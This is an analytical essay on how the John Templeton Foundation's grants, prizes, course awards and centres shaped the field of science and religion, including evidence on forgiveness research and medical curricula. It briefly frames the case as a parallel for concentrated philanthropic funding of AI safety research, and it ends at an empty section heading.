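# How the Templeton Foundation Shaped the Field of Science and Religion, and What It Suggests About AI Safety Funding

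## The Templeton philanthropies, the field they entered and what their founder wanted

Science and religion is the academic field that studies how scientific and religious claims, practices and histories relate to one another. Theologians, historians, philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and some working scientists contribute to it. Their questions include what caused Galileo's trial, whether prayer affects health, and whether modern physics is compatible with a God who acts in the world. Since the late 1980s, the largest source of money for this work has been the fortune of the investor John Templeton (1912–2008). The money has come through the John Templeton Foundation, which he set up in 1987, and two sister organizations.

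Critics have long argued that so much money from a donor with firm religious views pushed the field towards those views. Defenders reply that the money let scholars pursue questions that universities had neglected. AI safety research now raises a similar worry, because Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is by far its largest philanthropic funder. The Templeton case is about three decades older, so its effects have had time to appear.

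### The field before 1987

Scholars usually date the field from 1966, when Ian Barbour, a physicist and theologian at Carleton College in Minnesota, published *Issues in Science and Religion*. In the same year Ralph Wendell Burhoe published the first issue of *Zygon*, still one of the field's main journals. Robert John Russell founded the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley, California, in 1981. The American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in the sciences, had been publishing a journal since the 1940s.

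These were small operations, but the literature was already sizeable. Peter Jordan's *From Soul Science to Spiritual Information* (2022) notes that Templeton's first book on the subject, *The Humble Approach* (1981), has a bibliography of more than a hundred pages, listing hundreds of scholarly and popular works on science and religion. In that article and one other, Jordan, a research fellow at Oxford's Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion, reconstructs what Templeton thought.

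Historians, meanwhile, were working to dismantle the conflict thesis, the claim that science and religion have always been at odds and must be. The Victorian-era writers John William Draper and Andrew Dickson White gave the thesis its classic form, and the New Atheists, writers such as Richard Dawkins who campaigned against religion in the 2000s, later revived it. James Moore's study of Protestant responses to Darwin came out in 1979, and David Lindberg and Ronald Numbers published a collection of essays, *God and Nature*, in 1986. In 1991 John Hedley Brooke gave the fullest statement of the view most specialists now hold, that relations between science and religion have been too varied to fit a single pattern and that conflict is at most one part of that history.

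The field then grew quickly. Peter Jordan (2024), in *The Theological Significance of the History of Science*, lists new chairs, research centres, graduate programmes, journals and fellowships, and a widening of interest beyond Christianity and the West. Jordan also cites the theologian Philip Clayton, who dates the rapid expansion to the 1990s and attributes it to Templeton's money. In the earlier article Jordan goes further and credits that money with sustaining the field "almost single-handedly". These are informed judgements by people inside the field, but neither comes with an estimate of how large the field would have become without that money.

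### Templeton and his three philanthropies

Templeton grew up in small-town Tennessee, earned degrees in economics at Yale in 1934 and law at Oxford in 1936, and made his fortune in mutual funds. He bought stocks that frightened other investors. In 1939, as Europe went to war, he bought $100 worth of every stock trading below a dollar on the New York exchange. Of the 104 companies, 34 were in bankruptcy. *The $1 Billion Handoff*, a 2005 article in Christianity Today, quotes him as saying that three years later he had a profit on 100 of them.

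He thought about giving in much the same way. Nathan Schneider, in a 2010 article for *The Nation* researched with support from Type Investigations, says Templeton saw religion as an underpriced asset. Educated people expected it to retreat before science, so a little money would go a long way. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Donor’s Divine Intervention* (2003), Templeton said that big foundations such as Ford spread their grants too thinly, and that it was more cost-effective to concentrate on an area nobody else was funding. The field's dependence on a single donor was therefore partly a result of his strategy, since a donor who looks for an area without other donors will usually end up dominating it.

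The three Templeton philanthropies are the John Templeton Foundation in Pennsylvania, Templeton World Charity Foundation and Templeton Religion Trust. In *Transforming lives across the world*, Templeton World Charity Foundation says it was founded in 1996. *Tough-minded, and Principled*, Philanthropy Roundtable's interview from the early 2000s with the Pennsylvania foundation's executive director, describes three separate foundations, two of them chartered offshore, with combined assets of about $1 billion. Templeton told the Chronicle that he spread the foundations out so that political strife in one country could not wipe out the work.

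The Pennsylvania foundation was making grants of a little over $20 million a year in 2003, according to the Chronicle. Templeton added $550 million in 2004, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Templeton Foundation’s Assets Expected to Grow by 50%* (2008) reported assets of $1.3 billion in the month after his death, with more to come from the estate. By 2010 the foundation was giving about $70 million a year, most of it, according to Schneider, to programmes connected with religion and science. The John Templeton Foundation's *Vision, Mission, Impact* reports an endowment of $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $150 million given during that year.

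The John Templeton Foundation had given $2.13 billion by the end of 2022, according to a figure Jordan took from its website. An earlier version of the foundation's page lists $2.28 billion by the end of 2023, and adding the published amounts for 2024 and 2025 brings the total to roughly $2.56 billion. These totals include funding for work on character, free enterprise, genetics and exceptional talent, but exclude giving by the two sister bodies. Jordan points out that the foundation publishes no breakdown by area, so the share that went to science and religion is unknown.

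The founder's family ran the foundation for most of its history. His son John Templeton Jr., a paediatric surgeon known as Jack, was president from the start until 2015. Jack's politics and evangelical faith differed from his father's outlook. His daughter Heather Templeton Dill succeeded him and left when she reached the post's ten-year limit. Timothy Dalrymple, a philosopher of religion and former chief executive of the magazine Christianity Today, took over on 31 July 2025 (John Templeton Foundation, 2025). He is the first president from outside the family.

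### The story Templeton told about science

Templeton said in 2003 that he had formed his charities so that within a century people would know a hundred times more about "divinity and spiritual principles" than anyone had known before (quoted in Christianity Today's *Philanthropist Sir John Templeton Dies at 95*, 2008). Jordan's 2024 article examines why he expected science to achieve this, drawing mainly on four books that Templeton published between 1981 and 2000.

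In these books Templeton divides the history of science into two eras. In the older one, people pictured the universe as small, unchanging and machine-like, a set of separate parts that push on one another according to fixed laws. Anyone who knew the state of the parts could in principle predict everything. In the newer picture, which came from relativity, quantum theory and modern cosmology, the universe is vast, interconnected, still developing and only partly predictable. Chance is real in this picture, but Templeton insists that it works within limits, so that chance and law together keep producing new and ordered things. He sees a steady trend in this history, with nature appearing more complex and mysterious the further scientists look.

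Templeton thought each view of nature implied a view of God. A clockwork universe needs only a God who builds it and then leaves it to run. An open and unfinished universe suggested to him a God who is present in nature and always active. This second view led easily to treating research as a kind of revelation. In a 1976 speech he had already said that discoveries by natural scientists are discoveries about God, reasoning that if God is infinite, the universe cannot be separate from him.

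That reasoning came from Unity, an American movement of the late nineteenth century that taught positive thinking and healing through prayer. Templeton was a Presbyterian all his life, but his mother brought Unity's teaching into the home. He began reading its magazine at about nine and kept up with its publications for more than sixty years. Unity writers held that matter is an outward expression of divine thought and is less real than spirit. Jordan's main argument in the article is that Templeton presented his theology as a conclusion from recent science but had held much of it since childhood, long before he talked to physicists. When he read that matter becomes hard to grasp when examined closely, he was ready to see this as confirming what Unity had taught him about spirit.

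The argument rests on the order of events and the close match between the two sets of ideas. Jordan has no document in which Templeton admits to reasoning backwards, and so says only that the earlier commitments "seem to have" encouraged the reading. Authorship also complicates the argument, because Templeton wrote two of the four books with the scientist Robert Herrmann, and long stretches of them quote or paraphrase other people.

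Templeton assembled his history from the writings of Arthur Peacocke, John Polkinghorne, Paul Davies, Thomas Torrance and others who were already working on science and religion. These four all received his annual award, the Templeton Prize, Torrance in 1978 and the other three between 1995 and 2002. Peacocke and Polkinghorne also served for a time as trustees of the foundation. So the influence ran in both directions, and Templeton had absorbed ideas from the field before his money began to affect it. A resemblance between his views and those of a scholar he funded therefore does not show who got them from whom.

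The story has weak points as history. Keith Hutchison argued in 1983 that the mechanical philosophers of the seventeenth century kept God active in nature, because they thought matter was inert and needed God's constant activity to do anything at all. Brooke made a similar point in 1991. If they are right, the older picture did not imply the absent God that Templeton attached to it.

Still, the story gave Templeton, as an investor, a reason to spend. He believed that major trends tend to continue and often speed up, so if science was yielding more and more knowledge of God, it made sense to fund the next stage. Jordan suggests that the same spending would have looked much riskier to him if he had not believed in that trend.

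Jordan's 2022 article portrays Templeton as less committed to a single view. It describes him trying out several models of how science and religion relate: science illuminates religion, theology sits at the top of a hierarchy of disciplines, science and religion give complementary explanations of the same events, or they merge into a new subject. Jordan concludes that Templeton wanted to stir up interest in science's religious potential more than to defend a particular account of it. The two articles are compatible, because Templeton was quite certain that science and religion fit together, and that each does better with the other than alone, but undecided about how they fit. Such a donor can sincerely welcome many different answers while having already decided which question to fund.

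Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for both of Jordan's articles. Jordan discloses the grants and says that the opinions are the author's own. Parts of the work portray Templeton as an amateur whose history would not meet historians' standards and whose books scholars have mostly ignored, so flattery is not much of a concern, but the choice of subject might be. The articles are about the founder's ideas, and Jordan leaves it to future research to trace how those ideas became grants. There is little independent work to compare them with. According to the abstract for *Funders’ Dreams and Academics’ Reality* (2023), an American Academy of Religion conference session on the Templeton philanthropies, scholars have given the organisations and their founder hardly any sustained attention.

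### The charter, the public wording and the audits

Templeton wrote his beliefs into the foundation's legal documents. The charter's 1998 purpose clause creates a main funding area called "Humility-in-Theology" and lists his four science books as guides to its meaning. The funding area's aim is to multiply "spiritual information", especially through scientific research, as a supplement to ancient scriptures. Templeton used the term to mean tested knowledge about things like love, prayer, purpose and forgiveness, which he took to be aspects of an infinite mind. Another stated priority is to spread the teachings of Unity and closely similar organisations around the world.

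A governing document that the Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted in 2003 also sets targets for spiritual information. It should grow as fast as medical information did in the twentieth century, and the world should spend at least a tenth as much on finding it as on all of science. The same document directs the foundation to encourage open-minded research and "never advocate any particular religious theme or argument". This last instruction is in tension with the clause about Unity, though perhaps Templeton saw no conflict because he regarded Unity's outlook as the open-minded one.

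The scientists the foundation hoped to attract saw little of this vocabulary. Charles Harper, a planetary scientist who had worked at Harvard and NASA and held a diploma in theology, became executive director in 1996. Schneider writes that over the next decade Harper turned Templeton's vision into programmes that could look credible to scientists. In public, the foundation replaced phrases such as "spiritual realities" and "progress in religion" with "Supporting science, investing in the Big Questions". When Jordan looked at the website in 2022, the charter's Humility-in-Theology appeared as "Science and the Big Questions". The present mission statement mentions interdisciplinary research and conversations that inspire awe and wonder, but not God or religion.

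New wording can express a new purpose, restate the old one or disguise it. Harper's remarks suggest that the foundation was restating its old purpose. He told Schneider that it could support advanced science as "a form of theologically-significant research adventure". In the Philanthropy Roundtable interview he spoke of "constructively transforming intellectual life" and estimated that the foundation had reached about a quarter of one per cent of its potential. The charter did not change. The foundation dismissed Harper in May 2009, less than a year after Templeton's death, and a member of its advisory board attributed this to a disagreement with Jack Templeton over who best understood the founder's intentions.

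Templeton had watched other foundations move away from their founders' wishes, so he built an enforcement system that philanthropy advisers described as very rare. Every five years, three outside reviewers examine the grants. If 9 per cent or more fall outside his intent, the officers have a year to correct course. If they fail, the president and the next two officers lose their jobs. Around 2010, WORLD's *Honoring his father* described a body of about 75 members, drawn from the family, past prizewinners and the heads of organisations that Templeton respected. Changing the foundation's purposes requires 95 per cent of these members to agree.

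In Philanthropy Roundtable's 2006 interview *Dr. Jack Templeton*, the younger Templeton said that staff tied every grant to a specific section of the charter and that trustees had to reread the charter and bylaws each year. Officers also had to read his father's books. WORLD reports that staff first asked of any proposal, "Would Sir John want to fund this?"

Even so, the documents leave a lot to judgement. Bridgespan's *Preserving Sir John Templeton’s philanthropic intent* (2013) reports that Jane Siebels, a trustee, struggled to interpret more than 700 pages of instructions and concluded that donors who want their wishes followed should give the money away while alive. Templeton made education about voluntary family planning one of the charter's six principal causes, but by 2010, more than a decade later, the foundation had not started work on it.

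### Three questions about effect

Templeton's money may have changed what scholars in the field study, what they conclude, or the field's legitimacy, meaning whether researchers and institutions outside it accept it as serious scholarship. Any of these changes could have happened without the others, but people who argue about Templeton often confuse them. They treat a shift in topics as proof that someone bought the conclusions, or honest conclusions as proof that the scholars chose the topics themselves.

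All three are claims about cause, so each depends on what would have happened without the funder's money. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, and the right comparison differs from claim to claim.

A field's agenda is the set of questions it treats as worth studying, and agenda capture occurs when a funder's preferences, rather than scholars' own judgement, decide which questions those are. Counting papers before and after 1987 will not settle whether this happened, because the field was already growing and might have gone on growing. A match between grants and publications will not settle it either, since the foundation may have picked subjects that were about to take off anyway. The subjects a funder neglects are also evidence. A reviewer of Jordan's 2022 article remarked that Templeton wrote very little about environmental ethics or bioethics and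 that his philanthropies have given very little to either. But scholars who wanted to work on those subjects may have found money elsewhere, in which case the research did not suffer from the lack of Templeton grants.

It is easier to misjudge a funder's effect on a field's conclusions, as the conflict thesis shows. Historians were already moving away from this idea that science and religion are enemies before Templeton's foundation existed. Moore's book appeared eight years before the foundation, and *God and Nature* appeared one year before. Templeton disliked the thesis and most historians in the field he funded reject it, but those two facts don't show that he paid for the consensus. His money could have spread the historians' conclusion or increased the number of people working on it, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

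A funder can also change a field's conclusions without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten scholars hold one view of divine action and ten hold another, and a donor gives posts and students to the first ten. Twenty years later the first view dominates, although everyone has written what they believed throughout. Asking grantees whether anyone put pressure on them will not detect this selection effect, because nobody did. Detecting it requires comparing the whole field with what it would have been without the donor, including the people who left because they couldn't find a job.

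Templeton money could have raised or lowered the field's legitimacy. Chairs at famous universities and well-run conferences raise a subject's reputation, but a single wealthy backer with a religious purpose can lower it. As early as 1999, the physicist Lawrence Krauss was attacking the foundation in print for trying to connect science and religion. Without the foundation, the field would be poorer and less visible, but nobody could accuse it of being for sale. It is hard to say whether scientists would have respected that field more or never have heard of it.

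Good comparison groups are scarce because the money reached so much of the field. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, which predates the foundation, might have shown what the field looked like without Templeton money if Barbour had not given it $1 million of his 1999 Templeton Prize, a gift reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Physicist to Donate $1-Million of Award* (1999). Rejected applicants would make a better comparison. The foundation received 463 proposals in 2001 and made 124 grants, and the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed out would show more about the effect of the money than the careers of recipients.

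The charter, the books and the audit rules record what Templeton wanted, but they don't show whether he changed the field. That also depends on how staff interpret 700 pages, what purposes grantees have of their own, and what those grantees would have done without the grant. The family planning clause failed at the stage of staff interpretation. The auditors check whether grants match the founder's intent, so a foundation could pass every review while having no effect on scholarship.

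The documents also set out in advance what Templeton would have counted as success. He wanted far more research on spiritual subjects, and he expected it to point towards a God who is close to nature. In a 1995 memo quoted in the Type Investigations article, he described the foundation's main purpose as encouraging "the top 1/10 of 1% of people", and through them everyone else, to believe that progress in spiritual information is possible. These aims and expectations concern the field's topics, conclusions and standing, so they can be checked against the record of grants, findings and scientists' reactions.

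## Grant records and publication counts: how the money built the field

The John Templeton Foundation funded science and religion in several ways. Course awards brought teachers and students into the subject for a term, centres created jobs, prizes raised the winners' standing, and magazines and advertisements reached readers. Grant lists and publication counts document much of this and are the most concrete evidence that the funding enlarged the field, but it is hard to tell how much of the growth the money caused.

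### Course awards

In 1994 the foundation started the Science and Religion Course Program, which paid universities, colleges and seminaries to teach the subject. Templeton's co-author Robert Herrmann, a chemist, directed it. The program began by picking six existing courses as models for other teachers (Wertheim 1995, *The John Templeton Foundation Model Courses in Science and Religion*). Five of the six model-course teachers received $5,000 each. The sixth, Robert John Russell of the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS), received nothing because he was one of the judges.

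The six courses varied a good deal. John Stenhouse at the University of Otago sent history students to the archives to find out how nineteenth-century New Zealanders reacted to Darwin. Russell showed future ministers how cosmology and genetics bear on doctrines such as creation and sin. Wentzel van Huyssteen at Princeton Theological Seminary compared theology and physics as ways of knowing. John Albright, a physicist at Florida State University, and Edward Davis, a historian at Messiah College in Pennsylvania, both wanted students to see past the idea that science and religion must conflict. Some of Davis's students finished his course committed to the conflict view, but he counted that as progress because they now had better reasons for it.

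Thaddeus Trenn's course in Toronto came closest to the founder's own interests. Its core text was *The God Who Would Be Known*, in which Templeton and Herrmann argue that modern science gives compelling evidence of a creator. Herrmann also directed the programme that held up the course as a model. Each year the class split into believers who found the evidence obvious and sceptics who did not. Trenn, who did not teach the book as settled truth, used the split to argue that all knowledge, including science, involves some faith.

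The awards then grew to $10,000, half for the teacher and half for the institution. In the first full round, 173 people applied and 97 won (Haas 1995, *Sci/Rel Course Announcement*). That 56 per cent success rate was about twice the rate for all proposals to the foundation in 2001. The next call for applications was for courses that were balanced and "exploratory rather than dogmatic".

Most applicants came from departments where religion was already a normal subject. When Wertheim was writing, the programme had received 158 entries, of which 97 came from philosophy, religion and theology and 42 from science departments. Only a third came from secular institutions. Haas (1995) reported in *Science and Religion in the University* that most winners also came from biblical studies and philosophy, and that some philosophy and science departments at secular universities were unwelcoming. The awards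 were thus better at adding courses where the field already had support than at winning over scientists.

The programme ran for eight years. Gordon College, a Christian college in Massachusetts, administered it at first. CTNS ran it from 1998 to 2002 and pushed it towards research universities and towards Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CTNS's *Science and Religion Course Program*. That page gives the total as over seven hundred awards, while another gives nearly eight hundred. CTNS's published list of winners has 724 entries at roughly 570 institutions. At $10,000 each, those awards cost about $7.24 million, or $12,700 per institution. Workshops and administration would add to that, but the awards were cheap for the foundation, which in 2003 was giving away as much every four months or so.

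The list includes Harvard, Oxford, Peking University, Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and the Odessa State Academy of Refrigeration. First-round recipients included both Stephen Meyer, who became a leading advocate of intelligent design, and Robert Pennock, a philosopher who became one of its best-known critics, so the judges were not looking for a single view. Another recipient, David Lindberg, already knew the subject well, having co-edited *God and Nature* before the foundation existed.

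Other winners later held positions in the network that Templeton supported. William Grassie, who won in the first round, went on to run the Metanexus Institute, which distributed foundation money to hundreds of local projects. Jeffrey Schloss, another first-round winner, became a trustee. Philip Clayton, the theologian who credits Templeton with the field's rapid expansion, won in the second round. Three careers are weak evidence about a programme that made 724 awards, but they suggest that it helped the foundation find people to work with later.

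### What the winners would have taught anyway

Each award counts as one course, but the award didn't necessarily create the course, because the competition accepted courses that were already running. All five teachers who won money for model courses in 1994 were also among the 97 winners of the next round, and at least some of them presumably won again for much the same course.

Mark Stuckey, a physicist at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, says his cosmology course would have existed without his Templeton award. In *Science, Religion, Templeton Prize*, published in *Physics Today*, Stuckey (2001) writes that he and colleagues in philosophy and religious studies had built the course before they had heard of the programme. He was answering an earlier letter about the effect of cash awards on scholars' integrity, and he argued that Templeton winners were no more likely to compromise than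 people with government grants. He therefore had a reason to stress his independence, but the order of events is easy to check and he had little to gain by getting it wrong.

Edward Schoen's course at Western Kentucky University had a different history, which he documented on the university's *Templeton Course Award* page. He had introduced an elective on religion and modern science in 1991, but it never did well, and by the mid-1990s he and his head of department had agreed to drop it. Then, in January 1995, he went to a foundation workshop in Tallahassee on designing such courses. He came away thinking that the old course was too abstract for beginners, and replaced it with one for more advanced students.

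The workshop influenced the course's content as well as its level. The organisers had stressed the personal side of the subject, so Schoen added an ungraded paper in which students worked out their own reactions. The new course opened with logical positivism and Bertrand Russell's argument that science always defeats religion on questions of fact. It then covered Thomas Kuhn, Darwin and Freud, and ended with Ian Barbour under the heading "Integrating Science and Religion". Schoen planned to show that Russell had oversimplified the history. Most historians would agree with him, and he had been interested in the subject for years, so the foundation did not dictate his conclusion, though its help did affect how he taught the subject.

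Eighteen students registered in spring 1996 and ten took the course for credit, which works out at $1,000 of award money per student in the first year. Schoen thought their papers were the best mix of personal involvement and depth that he had seen in twenty years. He was writing to the foundation that funded him, and he thanked it warmly in the same letter. But he gives specific evidence that the course was about to disappear, which makes it more believable that the award saved it.

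A third award, at Baylor University in Texas, paid for a new class taught by a biologist and a philosopher, according to the university's *Baylor Receives $5,000 Grant From Templeton Foundation*. The money and the class came at the same time, but that doesn't establish whether the instructors would have taught it without the award.

An award might reward an existing course, save a failing one or start a new one, and nobody knows how often each happened. If most of the 76 applicants who lost in the first round taught their courses anyway, the awards made little difference to the number of courses. Some years after the programme ended, the John Templeton Foundation paid CTNS to assess it along with two other CTNS programmes, using written surveys of about 500 participants and some telephone interviews. Participants can report what they valued and whether they still teach the subject, but their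 answers can't show what happened to applicants who got no award.

### Centres, posts and seminaries

A centre can outlast an elective because it can keep hiring after a teacher retires. Russell writes that the foundation primarily funded more than forty years of programmes at CTNS (CTNS). During that time he taught over forty doctoral candidates and hundreds of seminary students, and he and his colleague Ted Peters started a peer-reviewed quarterly, *Theology and Science*. The centre raised over $25 million in programme grants, according to the Graduate Theological Union (GTU), a consortium of seminaries in Berkeley.

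In 2016 the centre's board handed everything to the GTU, including an endowed chair named after Barbour and a doctoral fellowship named after the physicist Charles Townes, both winners of the Templeton Prize. An endowed chair is probably the most durable thing a donor can buy in a university, because the post has to be filled again whenever its holder leaves, even if the donor's interests have changed.

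The field developed similarly in medicine, but with larger single grants. David Larson, a psychiatrist, founded the National Institute for Healthcare Research in 1991 to study how religion affects health, and the foundation gave it nearly $10 million over the next decade. The foundation gave a further $9.8 million over eight years to create a centre for spirituality and health at Duke University in 1998. By 2012 the Duke centre had published more than 200 peer-reviewed articles, and fourteen other centres on the subject had opened, ten in the United States and four in Canada and Europe, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Mind Body Links Uncovered by Templeton*.

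The foundation often let other organisations choose the final recipients. CTNS chose course winners, Larson's institute chose medical schools, and Metanexus ran some 300 projects in 30 countries, as reported in Vanderbilt University's *Major grant to help fund Vanderbilt research on science and religion* (2005). This makes agenda capture harder to identify. Scholars used their own judgement to decide which courses deserved money, but the foundation had already fixed the programme's subject. A biologist on such a panel could reject a weak proposal on science and religion but couldn't give the money to ecology instead.

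Grants to seminaries reached students who might never have chosen an elective on science. While Jack Templeton was still president, the foundation gave $3.75 million to a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society. Ten Christian seminaries were to share $1.5 million of it over two years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Why Templeton Wants to See Science in Seminaries*. Each would get an average of $150,000, fifteen times a course award, to add science to courses its students already took. The programme's organisers reasoned that congregations ask clergy about science and technology, although most clergy have studied neither. The programme also moved knowledge from scientists to the religious, the direction that worries the foundation's critics least.

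### The Templeton Prize

Templeton established his prize in 1972, fifteen years before he established his foundation, and gave the first one to Mother Teresa in 1973. He felt the Nobel Prizes neglected spirituality, so he made his own prize worth more. The organisers still adjust it periodically to keep it above the Nobels, and it is now worth £1.1 million, or over $1.4 million, according to the Templeton Prize (2026) announcement. At that value, about five years of the prize would pay for every course award the foundation ever made.

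The prize began as an award for religious figures. Of the 28 people who won it up to 1998, about five were natural scientists, counting Stanley Jaki, a Benedictine priest with a doctorate in physics. From 1999 to 2011, eleven of the thirteen winners were scientists or had trained as scientists. Richard Dawkins wrote in 2006 that the prize went "usually to a scientist who is prepared to say something nice about religion" (quoted by Type Investigations), and seven of the previous eight winners were scientists. The prize was for "Progress in Religion" until 2001, and for progress towards "Research or Discoveries about Spiritual Realities" from 2002 to 2008.

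The usual account of the Templeton Prize's shift from religious figures to scientists leaves out a later interruption. No natural scientist won from 2012 to 2018, when the winners included the Dalai Lama, Desmond Tutu, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga and King Abdullah II of Jordan. Scientists have won five of the eight awards since then.

The 2026 winner, announced on 21 April, is Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge. He made his name with work on the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil deposit more than 500 million years old. He is also known for arguing that the same features, such as eyes and wings, evolve repeatedly in unrelated lineages. He takes this as a sign that evolution is constrained, and that intelligence may be one of its regular products. This is close to Templeton's own belief that chance operates within limits. Conway Morris is a Christian and a critic of materialism,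 but he rejects intelligent design.

The prize can't have caused the work it honours in a case like this, since he set out the argument at length in a 2003 book. Its effect must be on other people. A young biologist may notice that a respected colleague can talk about purpose in evolution and receive $1.4 million and worldwide publicity for it. A newspaper reader may conclude that leading scientists take such questions seriously. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been measured. Critics have pointed out that many winners had ties to the foundation before they won, which would weaken the prize's value as a sign of outside approval.

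### Magazines, advertisements and journalists

The foundation spent money on both audiences named in Templeton's 1995 memo, the elite and the wider public. Since 1998 it has held small seminars for leading scholars, such as "Universe or Multiverse?". For the public, according to Type Investigations, it supported lectures, essay contests, the World Science Festival in New York and two magazines, *Science & Spirit* and *In Character*. For a time every member of Congress received a copy of *In Character*. The foundation also bought large newspaper and magazine advertisements in which well-known intellectuals answered a "Big Question" about God, science or markets.

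From 2005 the Templeton Foundation paid for the Templeton–Cambridge Journalism Fellowships, which brought small groups of journalists to Cambridge for seminars on science and religion. Such fellowships give reporters background, contacts and story ideas, which make them more likely to cover the subject and call the scholars they met, though the fellowships themselves produce no research.

*The Science of Forgiveness* (Worthington, 2020), a guide to forgiveness research for journalists on the foundation's website, shows how closely funding research and publicising it can be connected. Worthington is a psychologist at Virginia Commonwealth University who has received grants from all three Templeton philanthropies. An appendix suggests a forgiveness story for each holiday, and the text offers mass shootings, celebrity divorces and the 2020 election as further occasions for stories. He says his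 mission is to promote forgiveness "in every willing heart, home, and homeland".

Much of the advice is sound. Worthington advises reporters to use reviews of many studies rather than the latest surprising result, and to ask experts about the downsides of forgiving for the victim. But the guide is also promotional, since one of the main researchers in the area wrote it and one of the area's main funders published it. Nobody has shown how much coverage the guide or the magazines produced, so the claim that these activities built an audience rests mostly on what the foundation spent and intended.

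### Counting articles on forgiveness

The publication count that supporters most often cite is also about forgiveness. When the foundation began its forgiveness initiative in 1997, psychology journals were publishing fewer than 50 articles a year on the subject. They published more than 100 in 2000 and nearly 250 in 2008, according to Type Investigations. From 1997 to 2008, the annual number grew by about 16 per cent a year.

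The John Templeton Foundation makes a more dramatic claim, in wording it shares with Worthington's guide, that almost $10 million moved the field from 58 studies in 1997 to over 1,100 articles in 2005. If the annual figures are right, the 1,100 must be a running total rather than the count for 2005 alone. Drawing straight lines between the annual figures gives about 1,030 articles for 1998 to 2005, and adding the first 58 brings the total to almost 1,100.

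A running total is a poor measure of growth because it rises even when annual output stays the same. If psychologists had kept publishing 50 articles a year, the total would still have gone from 58 to about 460 by 2005. Philanthropy Roundtable quotes Harold Koenig, the director of the Duke centre, as saying that studies of spirituality and health since 2000 probably outnumber those of the previous 150 years. His comparison has the same problem. If he was speaking around 2012, it would be true of any literature growing by 6 per cent a year.

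The annual figures are better evidence, and they can be roughly compared with the growth of scientific publishing as a whole, which is about 4 or 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, 50 articles in 1997 would have become 86 in 2008, and at 8 per cent they would have become 117. The actual number was nearly 250. General growth therefore explains only a minor part of the increase, and the rest is due to something specific to forgiveness or to topics like it.

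Templeton's money is an obvious possible cause of the increase, but the annual publication count rose too soon for the grants to explain all of it. The foundation made its first forgiveness grants in May 1998, to 29 scholars according to Christianity Today. One grant gave £125,000 to the University of Ulster's *Forgiveness and the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, a three-year project of eight studies that began in January 1999. Very little from a project like that could have reached a journal by 2000, when the annual count had already doubled. Much of the first jump probably came from research under way before the grants, or from people the announcement had encouraged to write up what they had.

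Forgiveness research was already growing before 1997. Robert Enright at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had been studying forgiveness since 1985, according to the International Forgiveness Institute's *Forgiveness Research*. Christianity Today reports that a researcher who looked up "forgiveness" in *Psychological Abstracts* in the early 1980s found no entries. One library search is weak evidence, but going from nothing to nearly 50 articles a year without a dedicated funder suggests that the topic had some momentum. The foundation and Worthington themselves mention other causes, including the fall of Communism, Nelson Mandela's election and the easing of conflict in Northern Ireland.

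Worthington counts 20 grants from the foundation's first call and eight more from A Campaign for Forgiveness Research, a charity set up to raise money from other donors because the call had produced more good proposals than the foundation could fund. If each of these 28 grants had led to ten articles by 2005, which is a generous assumption, they would account for 280 of the thousand or so published. The grants could also have led to many of the others indirectly, by paying to train students, funding questionnaires that other psychologists used, or making the topic respectable, but supporting those claims would require tracing citations and careers.

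A comparison topic would help most. Revenge or shame would work better than gratitude, because the Templeton philanthropies also paid for research on gratitude. If articles on revenge also multiplied fivefold between 1997 and 2008, psychologists were probably turning to moral emotions in general, with the grants playing a smaller part. If they only doubled, the case for Templeton's influence would be much stronger. Growth since 2008 is even harder to interpret, because Templeton World Charity Foundation continues to fund and promote work on forgiveness, as Religion Unplugged's *Templeton Charity Foundation Expands Work On Forgiveness And Mental Health* describes.

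### Counting medical schools

Supporters also point to medical education, where only a handful of schools had courses on religion in the early 1990s, but three quarters of American schools had brought spirituality into the curriculum by 2010. Barnett and Fortin (2004) found courses on spirituality in medicine at 17 of the 126 accredited schools in 1994, at 39 in 1998 and at 84 in 2004.

Many of the published figures come from Christina Puchalski, who directs a Templeton-funded institute at George Washington University. She is the source for the three-quarters figure and for the claim, which Lamberton repeats, that just one school offered a course in 1992. Puchalski and Larson (1998), in *Developing curricula in spirituality and medicine*, put the number of schools offering one in 1998 at about 50, more than Barnett and Fortin's 39. Nothing suggests that she got the trend wrong, but articles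 that appear to confirm one another are often repeating her figures.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as teaching. American Medical News (2008) reported that 100 of about 150 schools offered something on the subject and that 75 of them required students to take at least one course on it. The foundation then paid for a survey of deans, the Duke Center for Spirituality, Theology and Health's *National Survey of Academic Leaders*, which found that 90 per cent of schools had some content on spirituality and health but only 7 per cent had a required course devoted to it. For most schools, "content" meant material inside a required course about something else. A later article in Health Progress still puts the figure at more than 75 per cent, but that figure includes any school with "some recognition of spirituality" or an optional programme.

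Some of the money went to schools that already taught the subject. Religion News Service (1996) lists George Washington University among six winners of $10,000 curriculum awards for 1996–97. Puchalski began teaching when only 2 per cent of schools offered such courses, which must have been before 1994, when the figure was already 13 per cent. Her award, like Stuckey's, therefore probably went to an existing course.

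The subject appears to have spread well beyond the schools the foundation paid. Of the roughly 50 schools with courses in 1998, 19 had received grants from Larson's institute, so about 31 had started without one. A few years later, about half of some 70 schools had Templeton money.

But the foundation had influenced those other schools too. In 1997 Larson's institute and the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents the country's medical schools, held a conference for teachers on putting spirituality into the curriculum. The foundation also paid for a task force of the association, whose conclusions went into a 1999 report on what every medical student should learn. A dean who had never applied for a grant could read that report and add a lecture. This may well have been the foundation's most efficient spending in medicine, but it makes the comparison unreliable because the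 foundation's influence could reach every American medical school.

In the Duke Center for Spirituality, Theology and Health survey, over 90 per cent of deans agreed that patients emphasise spirituality in coping with illness, but only 39 per cent thought it important to include the subject in medical training. When asked, 25 per cent said they would make more room for it if someone provided money and training. By then, about fifteen years of awards, conferences and model curricula had put the topic on most schools' timetables but had not convinced most deans that it needed more time.

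### The missing spending figures

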